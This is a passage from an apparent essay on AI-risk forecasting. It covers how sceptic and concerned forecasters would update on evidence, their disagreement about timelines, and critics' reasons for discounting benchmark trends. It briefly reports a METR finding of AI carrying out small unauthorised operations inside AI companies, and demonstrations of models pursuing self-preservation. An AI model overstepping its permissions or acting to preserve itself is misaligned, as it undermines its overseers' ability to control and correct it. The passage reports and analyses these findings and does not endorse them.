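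The sceptics as a group gave some weight to METR. Their median chance of catastrophe would have risen from 0.10% to 1% if METR or a similar body had reported these abilities, though they thought there was only a 1% chance of such a report. They would not have changed their forecast if several leading researchers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue intended goals, had halved their own estimates of the risk, whereas the concerned group's median would have fallen to 6%. These sceptics evidently gave more weight to a demonstration of ability than to the opinion of researchers from the other camp. Each side's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

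Forecasters could still disagree even after a demonstration. One sceptic, alias James, pointed out that models might only barely have the three abilities, and that the finding would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. METR's 2026 finding about small unauthorised operations inside AI companies is the kind of partial result he had in mind. It seems not to meet the question's conditions, so the question remains open until 2030.

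The project touched on timelines in two places. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the groups differed by about four centuries on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

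### Reasons for discounting the figures

Some people are unmoved by rapid progress on outside tests, for various reasons. Besides Erdil and the superforecasters in the pilot, they include Gary Marcus, Ramez Naam, the philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom FutureSearch quotes. A commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) accepted METR's data as the best available for extrapolation but warned against relying on them too heavily.

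| Who | Stated reason | What is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Models are still unreliable | Whether a high score means dependable work |
| Naam | METR's tasks are easier than real research, and AI's help is too weak to make progress feed on itself | The test and the inference |
| Ord | Recent gains came largely from using more computing power per task, which is costly to keep increasing | Whether the trend will last |
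| Erdil | Benchmarks are a poor proxy for progress towards human-level AI | The inference |
| Karpathy | Coding agents are hard to get working in practice | The inference |
| Superforecasters in the pilot | Physical barriers and human intervention would limit the effects | The inference |
| The commenter | One data set may not imply what people think | The inference |

None of the seven gives distrust of an evaluator as the reason. Naam expresses the most trust, vouching for METR's honesty. When Marcus complained about o3's FrontierMath score, he mainly criticized the laboratory.

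The clearest complaint about a judge in this material came from a participant on the concerned side of the adversarial collaboration, who used the alias Wesley. Asked about published demonstrations that AI models pursue goals such as self-preservation, he replied that his forecast depended so heavily on who was judging, and on what counted, that it was "essentially meaningless". His complaint was as much about an undefined standard as about anyone's honesty.

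Forecasters can also disagree about which tasks a score covers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI systems would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon more like hours or days. A forecaster who thinks AI research consists mostly of such tasks would treat the 50% horizon as a sign that automation is close, while one who thinks research depends on new ideas and reliable judgment could accept both figures and hardly change their timeline.

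Seven people is a small sample, and the way they were found makes distrust look rarer than it is. Someone who thinks METR or Epoch AI is part of the industry's publicity has little reason to analyse its charts, join a forecasting panel or spend 80 hours debating its verdicts. The Forecasting Research Institute's public sample may include more such people. Its members expected an eight-hour horizon seven years later than the experts did, but unfamiliarity with the subject could equally explain that.
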